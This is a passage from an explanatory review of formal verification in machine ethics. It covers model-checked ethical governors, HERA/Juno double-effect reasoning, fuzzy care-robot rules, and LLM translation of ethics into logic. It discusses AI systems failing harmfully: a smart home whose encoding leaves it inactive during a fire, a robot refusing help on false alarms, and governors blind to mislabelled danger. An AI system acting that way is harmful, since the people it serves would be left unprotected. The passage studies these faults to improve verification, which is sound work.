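| World in the proofs | a 5 by 5 grid, or random outcomes for four actions | every combination of labels for two tasks, and every combination allowed by the assumptions for three |
| Predictions | taken as given | taken as given |

Dennis's slides present the 2019 work under the heading "Linking verified version to the actual robot", but that link depends on how accurately the Python rules were translated into a model. AJPF normally runs an agent's actual code. Here it ran the model instead, and Python has no official mathematical definition against which to prove the translation correct. Bremner and colleagues recommend building a model checker that works on Python directly.

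A more serious gap is that the checker supplies the labels itself, so it never examines the Python functions that calculate them from the predicted distances. If a programmer reversed the function for the first law, the robot would prefer the tasks that left the human closer to danger, and the proof would still succeed.

The paper contains an example of this mistake. In its printed definition of the comparisons, the preferred task leaves the human nearer to the dangerous object, which contradicts the explanation beside it. The robot's code must have had the comparison the right way round, because the robot walked over to save the "human". A single trial is enough to expose an error like this, but the three days of model checking could not have found it.

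The proof also doesn't cover the simulator. Suppose the simulator predicts that a person is heading for the safe object when she is heading for the dangerous one. It labels every task as safe for her, the planner never runs, and the robot continues toward its own goal. The person comes to harm even though the module followed Asimov's laws on the information it received. Dennis's slides list situational awareness, or how a machine gets the information it needs to begin ethical reasoning, as an open question.

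The planner also limits the result. The proof shows that the module selects the best of the tasks it receives, but the planner produces those tasks with a rule of thumb written for this one arena. The authors accept that these tasks are unlikely to be the best possible even there. The tasks do not include shouting a warning, for example.

Both proofs also cover only single decisions, so neither rules out dithering like that of the e-puck robots. Proving a property of several decisions would require a model of how far the robot and the person move between them, and the labels don't include that.

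Engineers can at least watch for some of these problems while the robot is running. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which the model checker and a monitor on the robot use the same written set of assumptions. If the robot meets a situation that breaks an assumption, the monitor can detect that the proof no longer applies. After an accident, investigators can use the log to check whether the module chose correctly from the labels it had, as the proof gives good reason to expect. If it did, they can turn straight to the sensors, the predictions and the list of tasks.

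## A smart home that would not evacuate: correct reasoning from wrong rules

A machine with accurate sensors, good predictions and a verified decision module can still do the wrong thing if people gave it the wrong rules. Dennis and Fisher describe such a case in their 2024 paper, from their own work on a smart home program. Suppose a fire breaks out at night and the people inside can't find their way out in the dark. The program should switch on the lights and start an evacuation. But the builders had entered the lights' electricity use as a small negative effect. The program's ethical theory, the doctrine of double effect, forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one, so the program would not evacuate the house.

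### The model of the house

The ethical reasoning came from HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe it as a software library that evaluates an action by several ethical principles, including utilitarianism and double effect. They consider disagreement between the principles useful because it could lead a robot to hesitate and ask a person. Juno is a later reimplementation of HERA that the model checker AJPF can examine.

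Both systems reason about a model of the situation, which people write by hand. Dennis and Fisher give a simplified model of the house:

- **Actions:** turn the lights on; attempt an evacuation.
- **Background:** there is a fire, and no daylight.
- **Consequences:** the lights are on; people can see; people leave the house; there is danger in the house; people are safe.
- **Utilities:** −1 for the lights being on and 10 for people being safe. The model lists no others, so the rest count as 0.
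- **Intentions:** turning the lights on is intended to make the lights be on, and attempting an evacuation is intended to make people leave.

The model also has one mechanism for each consequence, which determines when it is true (∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not"):

- lights_on := turn_lights_on
- people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight
- people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see
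- danger_in_house := fire
- people_are_safe := people_leave_house ∨ ¬danger_in_house

The mechanisms must not form a circle, so the program can always work out every consequence of an action. They also define causation. A fact x causes a fact y, written x ⤳ y, if both are true and y would be false if we made x false and let the mechanisms determine everything else. Philosophers call x a "but-for" cause of y.

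An action a is permissible under double effect if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself is not bad: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. No intended consequence is bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended c.
3. Some intended consequence is good: u(c) > 0 for at least one intended c.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: if x ⤳ y and u(x) < 0, then u(y) < 0.
5. The utilities of all the consequences that come about add up to more than 0.

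### Four options, none permissible

The program can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The table shows whether each option meets the conditions during a fire at night. "Both" is treated as one action with the intentions of its two parts.

| Condition | Lights only | Evacuation attempt only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not bad | met | met | met | met |
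| 2. No bad consequence intended | not met | met | not met | met |
| 3. Some good consequence intended | not met | not met | not met | not met |
| 4. Nothing bad as a means | not met as printed | met | not met | met |
| 5. Positive total | not met (−1) | not met (0) | met (9) | not met (0) |

Dennis and Fisher wanted the program to do both, and they attribute its failure to condition 4. If the lights were off, people could not see, so they would not leave and would not be safe. Having the lights on is therefore a cause of their safety, and it has negative utility.

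But doing both also fails two other conditions. The model lists the lights being on as an intended consequence with a utility of −1, so condition 2 fails. The only other intended consequence, people leaving the house, has a utility of 0. Nobody listed their safety as an intended consequence, so condition 3 fails as well.

Because of condition 3, the printed model would not allow an evacuation by day either. People could then see without the lights, so an evacuation attempt would get them out and the total would be 10. But the program would still intend nothing with a positive utility. This problem is easy to overlook, even in a model that fits on half a page, and it may be a slip made in simplifying the model for publication, since Dennis and Fisher mention only condition 4.

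Condition 4 also contains a slip. In words, it forbids a bad consequence from causing a good one, but the printed formula forbids it from causing a neutral one too. That is why turning on the lights only to let people see fails condition 4. Lindner and colleagues' original version applies only to good consequences, so this option would meet it but would still fail three other conditions.

Condition 4 also stops the program from switching on the lights when people need them, but allows it when they don't. By day, people could see without the lights, so the lights would not be a but-for cause of anyone's safety, and the condition would not rule them out. The same definition of cause leads HERA to permit throwing the biggest passenger off a sinking boat to save the other three. He would drown anyway, so throwing him overboard does not count as a cause of his death.

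Doing nothing fails conditions 3 and 5 if we apply them literally, but it isn't clear that we should. Lindner and colleagues mark double effect as "not applicable" to refraining in their table of results, because they model refraining as having no direct consequences. The question makes no practical difference in Juno, because the program does nothing by default when no action is permissible. The house therefore stays dark during the fire.

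The utilitarian principle would have led to the correct choice. It permits only the option with the highest total, and doing both totals 9, while the other options total −1, 0 and 0. A program that ran both principles and asked a person whenever their results differed would at least have flagged the problem, though this would have helped only if someone was awake to answer.

### Moving the cost

Dennis and Fisher report that the original developers of Juno could not agree on a repair, and that they are now "moving to a belief" that the negative utility belongs further along the causal chain. In this repair, the lights being on would have no negative utility in itself, but would lead to electricity consumption, which would have a utility of −1. Nobody escapes because electricity is consumed, so the consumption would be a side effect and condition 4 would hold.

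After the repair, turning on the lights and evacuating also meets condition 2, because the lights now have a utility of 0. It still fails condition 3, because nothing the program intends has a positive utility, so the printed model would still not evacuate the house. The model also needs to list people's safety among the intended consequences of an evacuation attempt. With both changes, this option meets all five conditions, and the other three still fail.

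Moving the negative utility is reasonable here, because a light being on harms nobody. But a modeller could use the same method to excuse acts the doctrine is supposed to forbid. In the push version of the trolley problem, if we describe the man's body on the track as what stops the trolley, and his death as a further result of the impact, then his death is a side effect too. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel avoid this in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* by treating "dead on the track" as a single fact and by giving the push itself a negative utility. Whether the push passes the test for means therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides up the events.

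A different example suggests why condition 4 worked badly for the lights. In a 2017 dilemma from Lindner and colleagues, a care robot tells the elderly Mr. Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises more. This is a lie, but he exercises and becomes healthier. The false belief has a utility of −1 and his health has a utility of 5. Utilitarianism permits the lie, while double effect forbids it because the false belief is a means to his health.

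The lie and the lights have the same structure and almost the same numbers, yet many people would object to the lie because it arguably wrongs Mr. Smith, and hardly anyone would object to using electricity to save someone, which wrongs nobody. HERA assigns −1 to both, so condition 4 doesn't distinguish wronging someone from using a resource. Condition 4 also has no threshold, so it would forbid the evacuation however small the negative value assigned to the lights and however many people were in the house.

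### Why approval is not enough

Many dilemmas in machine ethics have no agreed answer, which makes it hard to state what a verifier should prove. One response is to ask the people affected, the stakeholders, what they value and in what order. If their answers are encoded explicitly, they can inspect and approve the encoding. Dennis asks in her slides, "So what is there to prove?", because a program that follows the approved encoding seems to be correct by construction.

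In Dennis and Fisher's smart home example, a stakeholder could read the model line by line and agree with all of it. Lights use electricity, people need to see in order to leave, and a ban on doing good by bad means sounds right. The problem appears only when someone works out what these statements imply together. Dennis and Fisher think many people would miss it, especially those not trained to follow a system's logical consequences. They missed it themselves, and they admit they had not fully understood the doctrine's conditions.

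This argument seems right to me as far as it goes, but it mainly counts against approving rules in isolation.

The builders could instead show stakeholders what the program would do in particular situations, and somebody would probably notice that it would not evacuate the home in a fire. Choosing those situations is still difficult. In *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018) considered a home program that could switch on a video game to keep a child quiet while the mother wrapped presents or watched television. They counted playing the game as bad for the child, so double effect required the program to refrain, and they called this the correct choice under the doctrine. A parent who approved the program based on that case would have no warning about the fire, even though a small harm is a means to a benefit in both cases.

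Stakeholders would also have to approve the description of each situation. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) argues that formalising the problem is as complex as formalising the moral rule. Its example is whether to make a vaccine compulsory. The right answer may change if a large part of the population is allergic to the vaccine, but a program can take this into account only if its model includes the allergy.

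### Two kinds of property

Since approval does not settle the matter, Dennis and Fisher propose checking two kinds of property. The first is whether the program implements its ethical theory correctly, which often means showing that it always picks the least unethical option according to that theory. The second is whether the builders chose the right rules. Checking this means picking a scenario, deciding what the program should do in it, and verifying that it does.

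The smart home shows why both kinds of property need checking. A proof that the program permits only what double effect permits could succeed, because the program applied the doctrine as written. The team also tried to verify that the program always chooses to evacuate in a fire, regardless of the time of day or other background facts. A double-effect program with the faulty encoding fails this check. Dennis and Fisher compare checking the first kind of property to verification and checking the second to validation.

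Somebody still has to decide what the right action is in each scenario, and people who disagree about pushing a man off a bridge will also disagree about which result the check should require. The method works best where the right action is obvious but the right theory is not. Almost everyone, including people who have never heard of double effect, agrees that a house should evacuate people in a fire. In her 2021 slides, Dennis listed such overriding safety concerns separately, as "sanity checking" along with legal constraints. That seems a useful distinction, because a failed sanity check almost certainly means that the encoding is wrong, whereas a failed check on a contested dilemma may only mean that the person who wrote the scenario disagrees with the person who chose the theory.

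The builders could make the house evacuate by changing the utilities, the causal description, the intentions or the doctrine itself. Each change would have different effects in other scenarios, so the builders need to rerun those scenarios after any change.

### Changing the encoding with the context

A value that is right in one situation may be wrong in another. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises this concern about HERA, because people must build its causal models in advance and the program cannot change them when its surroundings change.

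Lindner and colleagues had already partly addressed this problem by letting a robot hold several models at once, each with a probability. In their example, the robot does not know whether people value cake or death, so it begins with four equally likely models, one for each combination of cake and death being good or bad. After it observes somebody praising a cake and somebody condemning a death, the model in which only cake is good has a probability of 0.64. This method helps with mistaken utilities, but the smart-home model needed repairs to its causes and intentions, and Lindner and colleagues left uncertainty about those to future work.

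In 2021, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, took a different approach, in which people write down in advance how the encoding should change. A context specification is a pair

⟨φ, f⟩

where φ is a formula that is true when the context applies, and f is a function that turns one ethical encoding into another. In their simplest example, a program checks the house every ten minutes and turns off a light if doing so has a positive total utility. Having the lights off is always worth 1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. The program therefore behaves as follows:

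- **Day:** turning off the light does not affect visibility, so the total is 1 and the program turns it off.
- **Evening:** the total is 1 − 10 = −9, so the program leaves it on.
- **Night:** the total is 1 + 0 = 1, so the program turns it off.

Juno applies context specifications in a repeating cycle. It takes in perceptions, draws further conclusions from them, and resets its model to a default to prevent old updates from accumulating. It then applies the update for every context that currently holds, uses the HERA reasoner to determine which actions are permissible, and carries out one of them.

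If two contexts can hold at the same time, their updates must not give different values to the same thing. This keeps the result from depending on the order of the updates, but it can be awkward. Suppose the night context sets the utility of being able to see to 0, and the builders want the fire context to raise it to 10. Fires can break out at night, so the two specifications conflict. The builders would have to rewrite the night specification to apply only on nights without a fire. Dennis and colleagues leave better ways of handling conflicts to future work.

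Another way to repair the smart home is to add a fire context that sets the utility of the lights to 0. The 2021 case study does the same for leaving the house, which normally has a small negative utility. This matters for double effect because leaving is a means to safety. In the version of the model on Dennis's slides, leaving has a utility of −1, so without such an update condition 4 would forbid an evacuation even in daylight. The drawback is that somebody has to foresee each emergency. A fire context won't help if a resident falls on the stairs at night, whereas moving the negative utility from the lights to the electricity would.

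### What the 2021 check proved

Dennis and colleagues verified one property of the case study:

□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

Here D means that the agent has attempted an action, so the formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it attempts to evacuate the house then or later. AJPF checked every combination of contexts and every sequence in which they could change, and the property held for two versions of the agent.

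One version of the agent was utilitarian. The other used Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The team formalised this as a rule that if an action uses someone as a means, that person must also benefit from the action's goal. The Kantian agent would switch on the games console to keep the children quiet while a parent wrapped presents, because the children benefit from the presents, but it would not do so to let the parent watch television.

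The Kantian principle can only veto actions. On a quiet evening, it gives the agent no reason to prefer turning on the lights to evacuating the house. The team therefore used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the actions it allowed. This means the fire result for the Kantian agent depends partly on utilitarianism. The 2021 paper reports no such result for double effect.

The formula is also weaker than it may look, because it sets no deadline and requires only an attempt. Under the mechanisms in the 2024 example, an evacuation attempt in the dark would satisfy the formula even though it gets nobody out. A property requiring that people who can leave do leave would be closer to what the builders want.

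Dennis and colleagues also derive a general guarantee from Juno's cycle. The agent performs only actions that the HERA reasoner has judged permissible, except that it can default to doing nothing without approval. The double-effect program therefore satisfies the guarantee even though it does nothing during a fire, when it has no permissible action.

The method is probably most useful when users change an encoding themselves, for example because they have become stricter about screen time. The model checker can test the new version against fixed safety properties. If one fails, it can produce a counterexample showing a specific sequence of events in which the change has a bad result, which is much easier for the user to judge than a list of utilities.

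### Looking for faults in a set of rules

A person who doesn't yet have a scenario in mind can still look for faults in the rules themselves. Dyoub and Lisi do this with fuzzy rules, whose conditions and conclusions can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. They translate the rules into a Petri net and search it for four faults:

- **Incompleteness:** a rule needs a condition that nothing supplies, or reaches a conclusion that nothing uses.
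- **Inconsistency:** the same conditions lead to contradictory conclusions.
- **Circularity:** a chain of rules leads back to its starting point.
- **Redundancy:** one rule repeats another or adds nothing to it.

Their example, adapted from MedEthEx, is a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot rates the severity of her condition and her mental state, uses these ratings to estimate the risk of physical harm, and then decides what to do. The table shows the risk for each combination of ratings.

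| Severity | Good mental state | Average mental state | Bad mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low | low | low |
| Medium | low | medium | high |
| High | medium | high | high |

The robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again immediately if it is high. There are twelve rules, nine for the risk and three for the decision, and Dyoub and Lisi found none of the four faults in them.

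They then validated the rules against a reference model, which they say domain experts should supply. The comparison showed that the robot's rules ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. Under the reference model, the robot should try again later if those consequences are moderate or serious, even when the immediate risk is low. The structural checks could not have found this omission, because the original rules were consistent with one another.

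The reference is also incomplete, since neither model includes respect for the patient's autonomy as a separate consideration. In the MedEthEx case where a patient refuses an antibiotic because his religious beliefs forbid it, the correct action was to accept his refusal. The fuzzy rules rate the risk as medium when severity is high and the patient's mental state is good, so the robot would instead try again later.

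After adding the missing parts, Dyoub and Lisi tested two cases from the reference. The truth value of a rule's conclusion is the rule's certainty factor times the lowest truth value among its conditions. In the first case, high severity is true to degree 0.9 and a bad mental state to degree 0.8. The rule's certainty factor is 0.9, so high risk is true to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The model passes because this is above the 0.7 threshold in the reference.

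In the second case, medium severity is true to degree 0.9, while a good mental state and moderate long-term consequences are each true to degree 0.8. The reference requires "try again later" to be true to a degree above 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi calculate a degree of 0.64, so the model fails. They conclude that it contains errors that need correcting.

The calculation leaves out the final rule's certainty factor of 0.8. Including it gives 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the model fails by a wider margin. But the reference also fails the test, because it contains the same rules with the same certainty factors. Even if every condition were completely true, these two rules could give "try again later" a degree of at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The error may therefore lie in the experts' required value or in their certainty factors, and changing the robot's rules to match the reference would not remove it.

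## Applying the checks to systems that learn

The fuzzy care robot has twelve rules, which a person can read in a minute. Most AI systems in use today have no such list. They are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters set during training, none of them labelled "harm" or "consent". A model checker can verify that a program follows its ranking of concerns only if the program has one. GenEth does learn, but an ethicist names its duties and scores its cases, so it doesn't solve this problem.

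In their 2024 paper, Dennis and Fisher accept much of the objection. Existing methods still work if a system learns an explicit set of rules, but Dennis and Fisher think formally verifying purely learned ethics may be beyond current capabilities. They would still write down the properties they want, because engineers can at least test for them. Other researchers have tried to do more by putting a checkable governor around the learned component, checking its recorded decisions against formulas, or making the formal check part of training.

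### A governor around an opaque component

A governor can in principle supervise a neural network, because its checks don't depend on how another component arrived at a proposal. Cardoso, Ferrando, Dennis and Fisher built a general-purpose governor out of several BDI agents, drawing on Dennis and Fisher's 2018 point that different ethical considerations need different kinds of reasoning. A simulation can predict whether somebody will get hurt, but privacy may depend on where information goes, and autonomy on what a person has said they want.

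The governor has three kinds of agent. An execution agent requests advice when it reaches a choice the developer has marked as needing ethical reasoning. Evidential reasoners, one for each consideration, suggest actions and attach a score or verdict to each. An arbiter waits for all the suggestions, selects from them and returns the result to the execution agent.

In the first case study, a robot looks after a person who is walking around a grid with radioactive cells, the most dangerous of which are red. One reasoner covers the person's safety and another covers their autonomy. The person counts as annoyed once the robot has stayed close for four steps in a row, and the annoyance takes a while to wear off. Suppose the person is still annoyed and near a red cell, and the robot is some distance away. The safety reasoner suggests moving closer and the autonomy reasoner suggests staying put,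 each with a score of 3. The arbiter multiplies safety scores by 1.2, so moving closer wins by 3.6 to 3.

The safety score is lower near an orange cell, and the annoyance would outweigh any score below 2.5. When Cardoso and colleagues varied the multipliers over runs of 200 steps, giving autonomy more weight exposed the person to more radiation. Giving safety more weight annoyed the person more but did not reduce their exposure, because the warnings already scored highly.

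The second case study is a smart home that detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Its reasoners output yes, no or maybe instead of a score.

| Reasoner, by rank | Action it can suggest | Condition for a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | warn the parents | the parents are at home |
| 2. Legal | warn the authorities | smoking is illegal for minors, this is not the first time, and the parents are out |
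| 3. Privacy | warn the teenager | this is the first time |
| 4. Reliability | log the event | logging is on and there is a lot of smoke |

The arbiter forwards every suggestion with a yes. It uses the ranks to choose among the maybes only when no suggestion has a yes. In the published run, only the privacy reasoner returned a yes, so the house warned the teenager.

The ranks have less effect here than they appear to. A no removes only the reasoner's own suggestion, so the safety reasoner can't stop the house from calling the authorities. If several suggestions get a yes, the house carries out the first on the list, whatever its rank. If a teenager smokes heavily for a second time while the parents are out, the house could therefore either call the authorities or make an entry in a log, depending on the order of the list.

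Neither case study contains a neural network, but one could be added to supply labels from a camera, such as "tobacco smoke" or "person near a red cell". Bremner and colleagues showed how to model-check a decision module against every combination of labels. A proof of that kind would hold whatever network produced the labels, but it would not show that they were correct. If the network recognises 98 of every 100 dangerous situations, even a flawless governor will fail to react to the other two. Someone has to measure that error rate, and the measurement may not hold in a house or power station unlike those in the test data.

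Missing labels are also a problem. In the smoking example, the program had no information about the local law, so it treated smoking as legal. Similarly, if a network fails to report a fact, the program may treat that fact as false.

The arrangement is weakest when the same network proposes the actions and labels them. If a driving network fails to detect a pedestrian, it will propose driving on and label the road clear, so the governor will not block the action. Using separate sensors for the labels would help. The double-effect layer that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed for existing systems also needs access to the system's intentions.

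### Checking recorded decisions

Engineers can check a network's decisions against written requirements without looking inside the network. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, do this for COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and for a system that predicts whether a loan application will succeed. They combine operators for obligation (O) and permission (P) with temporal operators such as "always", and use Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of constraints can be true together.

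They wrote five requirements for each system. The loan system met three and COMPAS met two, and Priya and Rao conclude that neither is ethical. One requirement that COMPAS failed is that it must not label people as likely reoffenders on the basis of sensitive attributes:

∀i ¬P(η(x, i) → σ(x, i))

Here x is the system and i is a person. In the data, η is true if the person's recorded race is African-American, and σ is true if the person's risk score is 5 or more out of 10.

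The formula does not express the requirement. In logic, "if η then σ" is false only when η is true and σ is false. Forbidding this statement makes its negation obligatory, so the formula requires every person in the data to be African-American and to have a low score.

| Recorded as African-American? | Score of 5 or more? | Does the person satisfy the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes |
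| no | yes | no |
| no | no | no |

A white defendant with a low score counts as a violation, so any dataset with one such person fails, even if the system ignored race completely. COMPAS may well treat people differently by race, but this result is not evidence that it does. The matching loan formula has the same fault and would require every applicant to be a woman whose application was unsuccessful.

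The other loan requirements vary in how much they test:

| Requirement | Reported result | What the formula tests |
|---|---|---|
| Give every applicant a decision | met | the application is either approved or not approved, which is always true |
| Approve people who meet the financial criteria | met | every recorded applicant above the credit or income threshold got a loan |
| Treat similar applicants alike | not met | any two applicants with similar credit scores and incomes got the same decision |
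| Let rejected applicants appeal | met | the program defines "may appeal" as true for everyone it rejected |

The requirement to treat similar applicants alike is the most useful because it compares people with one another. Priya and Rao say that its failure reveals a disparity between men and women, but the formula doesn't include gender. It could fail for two women with similar incomes and very different debts. Any fixed threshold could also make it fail. If the minimum credit score is 650 and scores within 5 points count as similar, applicants with 648 and 652 are similar but may get different decisions.

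Even with better formulas, this would be a test on data, not a proof about all inputs. The paper describes the method as a bounded check of recorded decisions that doesn't examine the model's weights or training. A pass would cover only the people in the dataset, so it wouldn't show how the model treats new applicants.

The printed algorithm also doesn't match the reported results. It declares permission and obligation but gives the solver no rules for them, so the solver can assign them any values. Taken on its own, the COMPAS formula above would therefore be satisfiable on any data. The reported failures presumably come from a different encoding, and the paper's worked proof for another COMPAS requirement does omit the obligation operator.

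The paper also offers theorems about systems that keep learning. One states that a system biased in training will eventually lose the bias in use if it learns iteratively. This follows almost immediately from an axiom that iterative learning eventually removes bias, so the proof assumes what someone deploying the system would want to find out. Another axiom makes any system with an added explanation tool ethical, and a third makes any biased system unethical. Together, these last two imply that nobody could add an explanation tool to a biased system.

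Model-checking the learned behaviour itself comes closer to proof. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) present an algorithm that checks whether an agent that learns by maximising a reward has the right obligations, and another that changes its decision policy to meet obligations it lacks. They demonstrate both on toy grid worlds and on simplified models built to match what a neural network does. Such a check can cover situations that never appeared in a log, but the result applies to the network only as far as the simplified model matches it.

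For all these checks, somebody has to decide what the formulas should require. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) takes its requirements from documents that institutions already produce: an ethics review, a data protection assessment, the research literature and the EU AI Act. The requirements apply to how researchers collect and model financial data. Other people can inspect these sources, although somebody still has to translate them correctly into formulas.

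### Checks during training

Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump, of the University of Bremen, want formal checks to shape a system while it learns. Their paper *Formal Raising* builds on model raising, a proposal to expose a language model to moral values from the start of training. Companies currently do most of this later. Drechsler and Plump would also write selected values as explicit properties that a program can check.

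The part that compares actions has been built as a small C program. Each property has a priority, and some properties are hard rules. Like the 2013 aircraft agent, the program compares actions starting with their most serious violations, but it places hard rules above everything else.

Suppose an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth violates the protection of life (priority 100), while lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks lying above telling the truth without anyone having to write an exception for attackers. If two actions violate the same number of properties at every priority, the program reports that it can't decide, which seems better than picking one arbitrarily and presenting it as the ethical choice.

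Hard rules can have unwelcome results. The printed list makes non-discrimination a hard rule, but not the protection of life. If one action saves a life by using a discriminatory criterion, and another endangers that life without discriminating, the program chooses the second. In the paper's example, only a minor inconvenience is at stake, and the hard rule gives the right answer. A person approving the list from that example could easily miss the case where a life is at risk, much as the builders of the smart home missed the fire.

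For the learning system itself, Drechsler and Plump outline four uses of the check:

| Stage | What the check would do |
|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | mark situations as good or bad examples, or mark which of two actions is better |
| Adjusting the network | make the training objective depend partly on satisfying the properties |
| Ordering the lessons | turn conflicts and undecided cases into harder exercises |
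| Choosing actions | rank or remove candidate actions before the system carries them out, and save the results for later training |

The paper describes a design but reports no trained model or experiment. Whether the first three stages would improve a network's behaviour is an open question. Researchers could test this by training two small models on the same material, one with the checks and one without, and counting how often each violates the properties in new situations.

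Even a good result would not guarantee the trained network's behaviour, because learning from checked examples can make violations rarer without ruling them out. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to preserve the strict meaning of a hard rule in a training objective. Only the last stage can block a forbidden action, and its check is again a governor that depends on its labels.

The C program works on flags such as "endangers human life", which people set by hand in the examples. In one example, an assistant can either give a user the facts or use misleading emotional pressure. The program selects the facts only because somebody has already marked the pressure as a violation. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge this limit. Most of the difficulty is in recognising manipulation in an ordinary conversation, which another learned component would probably have to do.

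They also want properties that cover sequences of actions, and borrow notation from PSL, a language that hardware engineers use to specify how circuits behave over time. One property is that a dangerous action always requires authorisation, which has the same form as the rule about taxiing with clearance. Another is meant to require help soon after the system detects a threat to life:

always (life_threat_detected -> next_a[1..2](assistance))

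In standard PSL, next_a requires assistance at every step in the window, while next_e requires it at one step or more. A robot that helped immediately and finished the job in one step would violate the printed property, which uses next_a. The paper describes the formula as illustrative and notes that the exact encoding depends on the version of PSL, but the two operators are easy to confuse.

### Language models as translators

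Since writing such formulas takes time and expertise, Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model could draft them from policy documents. Formal tools would check the drafts for contradictions and redundancy, and human experts would approve them. Other researchers are already using language models to translate text into logic. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) translates legal provisions into a logic in which one rule can override another. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), language models translate moral cases, including 13 about euthanasia, into modal logic for the proof assistant Isabelle.

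This would let a prover reason about a dilemma described in ordinary language, without a logician writing the axioms. But the proof would be about the translation, which may contain errors. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies these errors, drawing partly on a study of 604,000 incorrect translations by students. A translator may reverse an implication, confuse "some" with "all", or add or remove a "not". When translating several statements, it may also invent one, leave one out or introduce a contradiction.

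A reversed implication can do a lot of damage without causing any error message. Take the rule about taxiing with clearance:

□(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven)

If a language model swaps the two sides, the formula becomes

□(B taxiClearanceGiven → B taxiing)

An agent that taxis without ever receiving clearance satisfies the second formula, while one that receives clearance and waits for another aircraft to pass violates it. Both formulas are grammatical and free of contradiction, so checking syntax and consistency would not reveal which one is wrong. For the same reason, the share of translations a solver accepts does not measure how many are correct.

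Researchers who verify ordinary software have the same problem. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) uses a language model to translate proof steps into logic, and warns that an unfaithful translation can cause false alarms or missed errors. The method reports every apparent error to avoid suppressing real ones. That is sensible when a false alarm only creates extra work, but a robot that refuses to help because of a false alarm may do real harm.

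A translator can also build the conclusion into the problem. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model Gemma extracts dilemmas from a text and encodes the competing duties for Z3. It is instructed to make the duties mutually exclusive when possible, for example by asserting a statement for one duty and its negation for the other. Suppose a man asks a friend whether his speech was good, and it wasn't. If the model encodes honesty as "tell him" and kindness as "do not tell him", Z3 will confirm that the duties conflict. It can't find the option of telling him gently, because the translation left it out.

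The experts who approve a translation would probably do better to look at cases than at formulas. They could take a few situations in which the right answer is obvious and compare that answer with what the formula implies. With a four-row table, even a person who has never studied logic could spot the fault in the COMPAS formula.

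## One dilemma put to all four methods

In the 2013 brake-failure scenario, the unmanned aircraft can turn left and, at worst, hit runway lights. If it cannot turn left, it must either turn right toward a member of the airport staff or continue toward a manned aircraft crossing the runway.

This comparison assumes that the staff member is alone, the manned aircraft has two pilots aboard, and a collision kills everyone in its way. The published scenario involves only a risk of collision, but the 2017 version of double effect can't express risk, and the aircraft agent's labels don't record how large a risk is. The ranks below come from the 2013 paper. Every other number is invented, and none of the answers comes from running the original programs.

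### Four encodings of the runway

For the aircraft agent, people must supply the ranks, and the planner must label each option. Turning right puts people (rank 3) and the aircraft itself (rank 1) at risk. Continuing puts a manned aircraft (rank 4) at risk. The agent compares each option's worst violation, rank 3 against rank 4, and turns right.

If the builders raise people to rank 4, the worst violations tie. Turning right still has an extra violation at rank 1, damage to the agent's own airframe, so the agent continues into the manned aircraft. Airframe damage decides who dies only because the planner's label for continuing omits the same damage, which hitting another aircraft would also cause. If the label included it, the two plans would count as equally ethical.

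GenEth needs duties, degrees and verdicts from an ethicist. Suppose the ethicist names two duties: to minimise deaths, and to avoid steering danger toward somebody who was not in its path. The ethicist then gives two verdicts about a runaway baggage cart. The cart should turn away from two people even if it will hit one person instead. If it would hit one person either way, it should stay on course. From these verdicts, GenEth could learn to prefer an action if

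- Δdeaths ≥ 1; or
- Δdeaths ≥ 0 and Δsteering ≥ −1.

On the runway, turning right scores −1 for deaths and −1 for steering, while continuing scores −2 and 1. Subtracting the scores for continuing from those for turning right gives (1, −2), which satisfies the clause about deaths alone. The reverse subtraction gives (−1, 2), which satisfies neither clause, so turning right is preferable under the principle. If the manned aircraft has only one pilot, continuing scores −1 for deaths. The reverse subtraction then gives (0, 2), and continuing is preferable.

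These numbers are the same as the baggage cart's, so GenEth can't distinguish the two cases. An ethicist who thinks pilots accept risks that ground staff do not would have to add acceptance of risk as another feature.

To apply the double-effect clauses, the builders describe the runway and everyone's movements, give each death a utility of −1, set the threshold at 0.5 and supply an obligation to save the pilots. The case then has the same structure as the trolley switch. Turning right prevents two deaths and causes one. The pilots would survive even if nobody were standing on the right, so the staff member's death is not a means of saving them. Turning right is therefore permissible, but the permission alone does not make the aircraft turn.

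Now suppose the ground on the right would steer the aircraft back toward the pilots and kill them if the impact with the staff member didn't stop it. His death then counts as a means of saving the pilots, so turning right no longer complies.

The consequence engine needs a simulator, a severity score for each outcome and an order of precedence, which here puts people before the aircraft. If each death scores 10, turning right totals 10 and continuing totals 20, so the engine selects the right turn.

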